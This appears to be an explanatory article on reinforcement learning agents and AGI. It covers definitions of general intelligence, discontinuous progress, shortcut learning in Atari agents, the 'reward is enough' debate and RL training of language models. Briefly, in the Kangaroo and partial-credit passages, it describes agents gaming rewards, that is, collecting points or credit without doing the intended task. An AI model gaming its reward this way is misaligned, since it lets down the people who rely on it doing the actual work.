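# How far reinforcement learning agents are from general intelligence, and whether their abilities could jump

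## What is a goal-directed reinforcement learning agent, and what would count as general intelligence?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and changes to earn more. Programs that learn this way have mastered Atari video games, chess and Go. More recently, developers have applied the same method to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the resulting agents can write software, operate a computer and work through a job of many steps. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that could learn and perform the whole range of cognitive tasks that people can. Forecasters disagree about how far today's agents are from AGI and whether the remaining gap will close gradually or in one jump. Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "agent", "general intelligence"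 or "jump".

### An agent on a playground slide

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a task simple enough to work through by hand. An agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. On each turn it can rest or climb. Resting earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing, but on the next turn the agent slides back down whichever action it chooses, and sliding earns sixteen times as much as resting. In the paper, both rewards halve every turn, which keeps the total finite. Fixing them at 1 and 16 makes the arithmetic easier.

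That is already a complete reinforcement learning problem. The state is the agent's situation, either "bottom" or "top", and the actions are "rest" and "climb". A transition rule determines which state follows each state and action. In messier tasks, it gives only the probability of each next state. The reward is the number the environment returns after each action. Textbooks call a problem with these parts a Markov decision process, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it in these terms. "Markov" means that the state holds everything about the past that matters for the future. Often the agent can't see the whole state, as in a card game where the other hands are hidden.

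A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it as a mapping from states to actions, either fixed or partly random. "Always rest" is a policy, and so is "climb whenever you are at the bottom". The agent learns by changing its policy based on the rewards it has received. At first it doesn't know which actions lead to rewards, so it has to explore. It must climb at least once, without a reward for climbing, before it can discover that going down the slide brings one.

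Which policy is better depends on how much later rewards count. The standard way to settle this is the discounted return, a sum in which each further turn of delay shrinks a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Resting for ever gives a return of 1/(1−γ), and alternately climbing and sliding gives 16γ/(1−γ²). The second policy is better whenever γ is above 1/15. Below that, the best policy is to rest at the bottom for ever. At γ = 0.95, climbing and sliding returns about 156, while resting returns 20.

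A discount below 1 also keeps an endless stream of steady rewards from adding up to infinity, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. But it limits how far ahead the agent plans. At γ = 0.95, a reward a hundred turns away loses more than 99% of its value, and Legg and Hutter put the effective planning horizon at 1/(1−γ), which is only 20 turns. Whatever γ the designer picks, some task will need more foresight than it allows. For example, a horizon of five turns is enough for noughts and crosses but far too short for chess.

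A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions to bring about an outcome and adjusts to what it observes. The slide-climber, which gives up a reward now for a bigger one next turn, is about the simplest example. A system doesn't have to want anything to fit this definition. The reward defines the goal, and somebody else decides what earns the reward. The same learning algorithm has to learn Go if it is rewarded for winning at Go, or a maze if it is rewarded for solving one.

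### Two kinds of agent

A reward-only agent starts from random settings and learns everything it knows from the reward it gets by acting in its environment, without first learning from text. Examples include DQN, which plays Atari games, the board-game player AlphaZero, and AlphaZero's successor, MuZero. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed (2021) grants that all three can adapt, but only within a special class of environments.

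How general such an agent looks depends on which part of it you examine. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes the training algorithm from the game-playing network it produces. The algorithm may work on several games, but the finished network plays only the one it was trained on. Chollet treats that network as a frozen product of the process that made it, much as a written proof is the product of a mathematician. Headlines about a machine that "mastered Go" usually refer to the network.

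A language-model agent is trained differently. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then add reinforcement learning and tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, the company credits the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (the work of making a model behave as intended), and offers a product that fills in online forms, updates customer records and tests software.

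The vocabulary of the slide still applies. The state is roughly the text and screens available to the model, an action might be a sentence or a mouse click, and the reward might be 1 if a piece of code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. But this agent doesn't start by acting at random. Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google in September 2026 for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word is an unusual narrow task, because doing it well takes grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world, so the range of things people can ask the model to do is open-ended.

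How far reinforcement learning agents are from general intelligence therefore depends on the kind of agent. A reward-only agent mostly lacks breadth. It would have to learn language, common sense and an understanding of other people from a reward signal alone, and it's hard to see what environment would teach all that. A language-model agent has a good deal of breadth before reinforcement learning starts. The doubts about it are how much experience it needed to gain that breadth, whether it learns anything lasting once training ends, and whether it can finish long work without supervision. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, raised the first of these doubts with Musser, saying that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the whole internet first.

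### Four definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected some seventy informal definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to one idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned the idea into a formula. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula multiplies the agent's expected total reward in each environment in E by a weight, then adds up the results.

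The measure needs weights because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, and an agent does well on the measure if it behaves as though simple explanations of its surroundings are more likely than complicated ones.

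Nobody can compute the number. Finding K requires knowing the shortest program that produces a given description. That means checking all the shorter candidates, some of which run forever, and no general procedure can tell which ones will. Even if K were known, there would still be infinitely many environments to test. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges this and presents a definition, leaving practical tests for later. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which attempts such a test, describes the original measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

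The measure can still rank some agents. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score. Chess takes a long description, so it carries a tiny weight, and Deep Blue is useless in every other environment. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, picks the best one nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random would score higher. No one knows where people would rank. Legg and Hutter suspect that they might not score very high, because so much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

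Chollet thinks a scale for all possible minds is the wrong tool, because human intelligence is itself specialised and human-relevant tasks are the only ones anyone knows how to assess. He also objects to measuring intelligence by skill, arguing that developers can reach any level of skill with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. His example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored. Given enough recorded play, the table could "solve" any video game while having almost no ability to generalise.

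He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. If two systems have the same prior knowledge and the same amount of practice on tasks new to both, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. His full definition, which uses the mathematics of program length, also accounts for how much the test situations differ from the practice ones. Agents that need huge amounts of play to master one game rate poorly under this definition. It may also be too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, and that others may suit other purposes.

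A third approach borrows from psychological testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard map of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing new memories, retrieving old ones, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for a tenth of the total, and only a full score amounts to AGI, so a system that excels at nine of them but can't form new memories does not qualify. The definition deliberately excludes physical skills. It also excludes professional know-how because it concerns human-level AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from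 AI that could do the work of a whole economy.

The fourth definition is economic. OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* takes this to require both breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each step. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, or whether an agent that beats a human accountant but costs ten times as much has outperformed her.

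OpenAI's leaders disagree about how useful the term AGI is. At Astra's launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the model met the bar for AGI. Days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times. The launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, Business Standard notes. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the principles Altman published in April 2026 give AGI less prominence than OpenAI's Charter did.

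To see how much the definitions differ, imagine a system called Clerk. Its makers have collected vast numbers of recordings of people doing every common job, and trained Clerk on each job separately. It now does most paid work better than people do, without supervision. When a job changes, the makers record people doing it again and retrain Clerk. Clerk remembers nothing from one day to the next, and to learn a newly invented card game it needs a hundred thousand practice hands, while a child needs ten.

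Clerk easily meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, but it fails the psychometric one because it can't store new memories. It does even worse by Chollet's standard, since nearly all of its skill comes from data its makers supplied. No agent's universal intelligence can be computed, but the argument about Deep Blue suggests that Clerk's is low. Jobs are complicated environments with minute weights, and Clerk does badly in the simple, unfamiliar environments that carry most of the weight. A version of Clerk with no job training, but with a good memory, an educated adult's full range of abilities and that adult's speed at learning card games, would pass the psychometric test. It would fail OpenAI's, because a well-educated adult doesn't outperform professionals at most jobs.

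In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) ran a similar exercise on a claim that people do make, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under definitions based on task performance. The psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions did not support it, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence of AI replacing labour. These verdicts shouldn't carry much weight, because they are one person's scoring, in a preprint, of evidence from 2024 and 2025. It still seems right that the definitions measure different quantities, and that better data about a system won't make them agree.

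### What would count as a jump

A system can cross the threshold for AGI gradually or suddenly, so reaching AGI would not by itself show that progress had jumped. Judging whether progress was sudden requires a measure that people have tracked for some time. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers a workable definition of a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement.

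AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses computer chess as its example. On a long-running list of ratings for chess programs, the best rating climbed fairly steadily for years, then jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. If ratings had been rising by 40 points a year, for instance, a new program that beat the old record by 200 points would be a discontinuity of about five years.

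Two features of this definition matter for AGI. First, it involves judgement, because someone has to decide what the past trend was. The same jump looks smaller against a curve that was already bending upwards than against a straight line. Second, it excludes the first appearance of anything. The number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress in one step, but trivial. Likewise, the first AGI, however defined, doesn't count as a discontinuity merely by being first. Some broader measure with a history, such as the share of paid work that machines can do, would also have to jump.

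Some people who expect a sudden change in AI have something other than a discontinuity in mind. "Capability transition" is a looser term for any large change in what AI systems can do, and it covers at least three things. One is the jump in level just described, and another is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Suppose an index of AI ability has been gaining 10 points a year. If a single new model adds 50 points and the old pace then resumes, that is a five-year discontinuity. If the pace instead doubles to 20 points a year and stays there, no single model stands out, but after five years the index is also 50 points ahead of the old trend, and the gap keeps growing. AI Impacts makes this distinction about the best-known scenario of rapid progress, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. It says this feedback loop would "not strictly" be a discontinuity, because each step is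 only a little faster than the last, though fast enough growth might feel like one to people living through it.

The remaining sense is a change in how systems are organised. AI Impacts makes a related point about human evolution, noting that it is unclear whether people outdid other apes through much better individual minds or through much better group intelligence, with language letting them pool what they knew. If the group mattered most, tests on one human at a time would have missed most of the change. Similarly, a large number of AI agents could divide up work and share what they find, achieving together what none of them could do alone. Tests of single models might not show this change.

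## How well do agents trained only by reward cope with situations they have not met?

Agents that learn only from reward tend to cope badly with situations outside their training, even when the new situation is easier. This is easy to miss because researchers have mostly tested them on the same games they trained on. Chollet's distinction between the learning algorithm and the finished network helps to judge how general each agent was.

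### The record from Atari to XLand

DeepMind's DQN, first published in 2013 and in fuller form in 2015, learned to play Atari games. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that DQN chose joystick moves directly from the raw pixels on the screen, whereas earlier approaches relied on features that people had designed by hand. DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design for many games but trained a separate network for each, and the one that played Breakout was useless at Pong.

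With AlphaZero and MuZero too, the training method carried over to a new game but the trained player did not. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes how it learned openings, endgames and when to play safe from that reward alone. The same algorithm learned a different set of skills when applied to chess. MuZero, which came later, was not given the rules, and learned its own model of each game well enough to plan with it.

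In 2020, Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, including a few on which earlier agents had failed. It did so with a meta-controller, a component that adjusts how much the agent explores and how heavily it discounts later rewards. This was an impressive result for one algorithm, but it produced a separate specialist agent for each game.

In 2021, DeepMind tried to train a general agent in XLand, a simulated 3D world whose software generates enormous numbers of games. The agent received a description of its goal along with what it saw. After training on many of these games, a single network could make a decent attempt at ones it had never practised, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. AdA, a successor from 2023, had a memory and got several tries at each new task. It improved from one try to the next without any change to its network,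 and DeepMind reported that it adapted about as fast as people did. These two agents are the best evidence that reward alone can produce an agent that copes with novelty, but every new task took place in the same kind of world, with the same controls and with goals built from the same parts.

### Easier games, worse scores

A new game is a hard test, and people often struggle with one too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) instead gave agents an easier version of an Atari game they had already mastered.

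Their tool, HackAtari, changes games by overwriting values in the console's memory, since the original source code is proprietary. It offers more than 200 variations. Some change only colours, while others remove enemies or hold moving objects still. The researchers tested six agents that learn from pixels. DQN and three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN) estimate how much reward each action will bring, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. Each had trained on the ordinary game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, and had no further training before being tested on the altered version.

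For comparison, the researchers recruited people aged 18 to 73 online and assigned each of them one game. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the ordinary game for 15 minutes as a test, then played the altered version for another 15. Fifteen minutes is 54,000 frames, so the agents had trained for about 3,700 times as long as the people practised.

These are typical scores on six of the 15 games in the comparison, first on the ordinary version and then on the altered one:

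| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all the cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and motionless | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Pong: the opponent freezes after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
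| Ms Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In the game Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a busy road. Agents trained with PPO for the equivalent of 39 days mostly failed to get the chicken across when the traffic was stopped, even though they only had to move it forward.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did clearly worse on Ms Pac-Man and slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also raises the reward for a robbery. It's doubtful whether the changes to these two games make them easier.

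To compare changes across games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract what a player pressing buttons at random would score:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

M is the player's score and R is the score from random play. A result of 0 means no change, and −100% means the player scores the same as random button-pressing. IMPALA's change on Ms Pac-Man is −87%. IMPALA lost the least of the six pixel-based agents, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

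Even so, IMPALA stayed above the level of expert human players on average across 17 games and some 30 variations, with the top and bottom quarters of results left out. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because an agent that starts well above expert level can lose a lot and still be ahead. IMPALA would probably still outscore a beginner on a slightly altered Atari game, but its high scores didn't come from the kind of understanding that would let it easily play a simpler version.

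### The Pong shortcut

Pong is the clearest example of what goes wrong. It is a video game version of table tennis in which two paddles slide up and down, and the first side to 21 points wins. To return the ball, a player must move its paddle to where the ball will arrive.

The computer opponent always moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. During ordinary play, the height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball. An agent can return shots by watching the ball, or by watching the opponent's paddle and working out where the ball must be. Both methods win points and earn the same reward, so nothing in training pushes the agent towards watching the ball.

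Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found agents using the second method, which is hard to spot from outside. Researchers often check what a network attends to by mapping the screen regions that most affect its choices. For PPO on Pong, the map highlights the ball and both paddles, as it would for a player who understood the game.

Blüml and colleagues tested whether Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle by breaking the link between its movement and the ball's. Their program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory and, whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height, so it stands still. The ball behaves as before, so the change should barely affect a player who watches it. IMPALA kept winning, but PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15, and DQN went from winning by 19 to losing by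 15. The people in the study lost both versions, by about 15 points in the original and about 12 in the modified game, a difference well within the noise.

In what researchers call shortcut learning, an agent learns to rely on a cue that accompanies success in training but doesn't cause it. The agent then fails in situations where the cue no longer predicts success. More practice on the same game doesn't help, because the cue still works there.

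Agents cope somewhat better when they receive the objects on the screen already picked out, instead of raw pixels. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents of this kind, and a PPO agent still won the altered Pong by 12 points. Colour changes barely affected these agents, and the performance of the best of them, which choose actions with decision trees, fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game plays still caused large drops. This approach also requires someone to decide in advance what counts as an object, which is the kind of hand-built knowledge that DQN did without.

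The failure in Kangaroo looks different. The player is a mother kangaroo climbing to reach her joey, and she can also score by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. When the monkeys were removed, PPO and IMPALA scored nothing. The agents had learned to earn points, which the designers had assumed would reflect progress toward the rescue, so it seems a little harsh to say that the agents misunderstood the task.

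### Frozen agents against practising people

The comparison with people is less exact than it looks from the headline numbers. The human players all played the altered game last, after 25 to 30 minutes of practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents were frozen. No second group of people replayed the ordinary game, so it is unclear how much of the players' improvement came from practice alone. Retraining PPO on a version of Freeway with parked cars might well fix the problem, so the results are much better evidence about the trained network than about the learning algorithm.

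People also started from low scores on most games, while PPO already scored 99 in Boxing and could only go down. People may have had a hint too, since an example of the instructions reproduced in the paper tells the player that all the cars have stopped, although the researchers also asked participants to guess what had changed. And people already know from experience that stationary cars are safe to walk past. None of this explains why an expert agent should collapse when its boxer changes colour, but it weakens the claim about how much better people are at adapting.

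The description of the experiment gives the number of participants as 128, but the results section gives 134. According to an appendix, 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions, so 128 is probably right. That leaves eight or nine people per game, and the human averages are very uncertain. On the altered Frostbite, the average human score of 7,540 has a 95% confidence interval from 1,369 to 15,306.

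Blüml and colleagues also use "intelligence" narrowly, to mean the ability to adapt to simplified versions of tasks that involve relations between objects, and they acknowledge that results from stylised Atari games may not carry over to realistic settings. They tested standard agents rather than the strongest ones. The study didn't include Agent57, MuZero or any agent with training as varied as XLand's, so it doesn't test whether broad training prevents shortcuts.

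Other researchers have built on the finding. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari games from scratch so that their logic is easy to edit. It treats shortcut learning as established, though the HackAtari study is part of the evidence it cites. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 ordinary Atari games and uses HackAtari's variations to test how well they generalise. As the variations become more popular, the risk grows that developers will tune their agents to them, as Blüml and colleagues foresee.

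### Is reward enough?

Silver and colleagues, all four of them at DeepMind when they wrote, made the boldest case for reward-only learning. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A single number, the reward, can represent a very wide range of goals.
2. In a rich enough environment, even a simple goal takes many abilities to achieve well. A squirrel that wants to stay fed has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead would-be thieves.
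3. So an agent that maximises reward in such an environment must have those abilities, and no one needs to build or train them separately.
4. Agents can learn to maximise reward by trial and error, and powerful ones in rich environments will in practice become generally intelligent.

The first three steps make up what Silver and colleagues call the hypothesis. The fourth is a separate conjecture, and it matters most to anyone trying to build AGI. A perfect reward-maximiser on Earth would no doubt be brilliant, but trial and error may not get anywhere near one in reasonable time, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience it would take.

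"Reward is Enough" gives the example of an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do very well, the agent might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps found a pebble company. Collecting the first pebble is fairly easy, but an agent exploring at random would have trouble finding the many further steps needed to found a company.

Blüml and colleagues end their paper by arguing against Silver and colleagues' thesis. They say reward alone won't produce agents that truly understand, at least without the right built-in assumptions and the right tests. This is only partly an answer, because the thesis concerns abilities that an environment repeatedly requires. Ordinary Pong never requires an agent to track the ball separately from the opponent, so the agent didn't learn to. Silver and colleagues also define generalisation as coping with the changing circumstances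 of one long life in a complex world, such as an animal finding a new fruit tree every day. A fixed game of Pong has no such changes.

If this defence attributes every failure to an environment that wasn't rich enough, it needs a definition of "rich enough", but Silver and colleagues deliberately leave open which environment would do. Coincidences like the one between paddle and ball will turn up in any training world, even a very large one. Results from XLand suggest that variety removes many of them. It is unknown how much variety agents would need to reach human breadth, and someone would have to build all of it.

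### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that intelligence may come from maximising reward but deny that a single number is enough to represent that reward. They think the reward should be a vector, a list with one entry for each aim, because real agents have to balance conflicting aims.

Part of their case is mathematical. The usual way to squeeze several aims into one number is a weighted sum. Suppose a cleaning robot has three policies, and each earns points for cleanliness and for quiet. The thorough policy earns (10, 0), the silent one (0, 10) and a compromise (4, 4). With weight w on cleanliness and 1 − w on quiet, the totals are

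$$10w, \qquad 10(1-w), \qquad 4.$$

Whatever w is, one of the first two totals is at least 5, so the robot never chooses the compromise. But an owner who can't stand either a filthy house or constant noise would prefer the compromise.

This refutes weighted sums, but a designer could combine the two scores into a single number in other ways. For example, if the robot's reward at the end of the day were the lower of its two scores, the compromise would earn the most. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger example in strict priorities, such as never trading any amount of safety for any amount of cleanliness, which in general no single number can represent. They also reject Silver and colleagues' dismissal of multiple objectives as a special case. A single reward is just a list with one entry, so the vector version is the more general of the two.

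They also argue that an agent that sees only its total reward has no basis for adjusting when the makeup of that total changes, while one that sees the parts separately can learn about all of them, even those that count for little at the moment, and switch quickly when its goals change. In Kangaroo, an agent that separately tracked the rewards for punching monkeys and rescuing the joey might have been better able to switch to the rescue when the monkeys disappeared, although no one tested this. Separate rewards wouldn't have helped in Pong, where the agent had the right goal but used the wrong cue.

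Vamplew and colleagues also point to animals, which have distinct drives for hunger, thirst and pain that work on different timescales. But they agree that a single reward could be enough for learning, imitation and the basics of language. They disagree with Silver and colleagues about the form of the reward, which does not resolve the doubts about trial and error.

### Can reinforcement learning design itself?

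In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander considers an ability missing from Silver and colleagues' list: designing reinforcement learning agents. People can do this, so a general intelligence should be able to as well, and if reward is enough for general intelligence, it must be enough for this ability too. Alexander argues that going through abilities one at a time will never settle whether reward is enough, because each success adds another ability to explain. Once agents can learn chess, they should also be able to design agents that learn chess, then agents that design such agents, and so on.

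He sketches an environment that might shorten this process. In it, a "parent" agent must write the code for a "child" agent in a set number of keystrokes, along with a proof that the child will always produce an action rather than get stuck in an endless loop. The environment then scores the child, and the parent receives that score as its reward. The number of keystrokes varies at random and the parent can't choose it, so the parent gains nothing by writing trivial children for quick rewards.

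A scoring rule is still missing. A good one would have to measure how capable an agent is across many environments, and the best-known candidate, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, can't be computed. Alexander suggests trying one of the computable approximations, but he doubts that today's agents would produce impressive child agents. He has shown that advocates of reward-only learning still have to explain an important ability, though not that such learning must fail here.

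He also rejects the appeal to evolution as a case of reinforcement learning that clearly worked. He argues that evolution involves no rewards, and that it's hard even to define what the reward would have been. An organism with twenty weak offspring may be less fit than one with three strong ones, and which is fitter depends on descendants that don't exist yet. Silver and colleagues take the looser view that reproductive success is one possible reward signal.

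DeepMind has since answered part of Alexander's challenge. In *Nature* in 2025, a team that included Silver described a learning rule found by computer. A population of agents trained in many environments while a second process adjusted their shared learning rule to increase the reward they earned. The resulting rule beat hand-designed ones on Atari and also did well on games not used in the search. Reward can therefore help to discover how to learn from reward, which supports Silver and colleagues' case. But people set up the search, and Alexander's test requires an agent to write another agent's code, which none did here. A better learning rule also doesn't prevent shortcuts by itself. It still trains a separate network for each Atari game, and that network can still come to rely on the opponent's paddle.

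Dreamer 4, also from 2025, addresses the problem of experience instead. It learns a simulation of Minecraft from recordings and then practises inside that simulation. It obtained diamonds, which takes a long chain of steps, without practising in the game itself. However, it did not learn from reward alone, because the recordings were of people playing and gave it human examples of what to do before it earned any reward. Silver and colleagues had warned in 2021 that recorded data mostly helps with problems whose solutions are already in it. Dreamer 4 could practise beyond what the players had done, but only in a simulation learned from recordings of their play.

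## How does reinforcement learning turn a language model into an agent, and what does it add?

A pretrained language model can write something that looks like the solution to a maths problem, but its training didn't score it on whether the answer was right. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems, checks its answers and adjusts it to make correct ones more likely. If the model is also given tools, the same procedure trains it as an agent. Researchers agree that this improves performance on the tasks used in training, but they disagree about whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, and about how much more of it developers can afford.

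### Eight attempts at one problem

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers a program can check. In maths the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the basic version, in which a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then works as follows:

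1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. It picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. The checker gives each answer its reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is that answer's "advantage".
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

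Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the formula for the advantage of answer *i*. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success affects the model more than a common one. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero, so the model learns only from problems it solves some but not all of the time.

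The method is also blunt, because it reinforces every token in a right answer equally, including any false start that the model later corrected. It works because the algorithm repeats the comparison over many problems, and useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. In their main experiments, Khatri and colleagues used 48 problems with 16 answers each for every update, and allowed the model about 12,000 tokens of thinking per answer. Most versions of the algorithm also limit how far one update can change a token's probability, and some add a penalty for drifting from the original model.

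### From answers to actions

Training an agent uses a longer version of the same loop. A coding agent might start with a bug report and a command line. The model writes a command, the harness (the software around the model) runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model reads that and writes the next command. After perhaps a hundred steps, the agent signals that it has finished, and the checker runs the tests. Eight attempts at the same bug give eight rewards, which the same formula converts into advantages. The update normally skips the text that the tools returned, since the model didn't write it.

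The single reward at the end now has to cover a hundred decisions. An agent that finds the bug immediately but then breaks something else gets 0, the same as one that never opens the right file. Developers can give partial credit, for instance for each test passed, but then someone has to decide what deserves credit. The agent may also learn to collect the credit without doing the job, as the Atari agents did when they punched monkeys and ignored the joey. The method also needs a checker, which many kinds of work don't have.

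### New abilities or better odds

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities by giving models many attempts. They let the original "base" model and the trained model try each problem *k* times, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. The share of problems solved in this way is pass@k. For a single problem that a model gets right with probability *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success is

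$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. If training raises the chance per attempt to 80%, users will see an enormous improvement, but pass@256 will barely change.

Now suppose the base model solves a second problem 1% of the time, using an unusual approach. Training suppresses that approach because it rarely earned a reward elsewhere, and the model's chance of solving the second problem drops to zero. Across the two problems, average success on a single attempt rises from 1.5% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

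Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems involving images. Trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. During one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) beat its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school maths contest, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could.

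With enough attempts, the base model could have guessed the right number, so Yue and colleagues read its working. Of the 25 problems from an easier benchmark that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning behind it. They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that they were the kind of answer it already tends to write. This second check adds little because it used only two problems.

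They did find that distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate the worked answers of a stronger one, widened the range of solvable problems. A small model trained this way beat its base model at every number of attempts. This makes sense if imitation can teach a model new approaches, while reinforcement learning can only select among those it already has.

The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that trained for longer and reported broader coverage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 maths problems and tested them with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Their maths results mostly matched those of Yue and colleagues. But on BoxNet, a task from a different collection, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%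 on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). Adding some programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. So whether coverage grows or shrinks depends on the model, the training problems and the test.

Cheng and colleagues also collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and used a language model to sort them by strategy. The trained Qwen used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. However, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, the base model compared every pair of items in all 16 answers, while the trained model used a much faster binary search in 11 of its 16.

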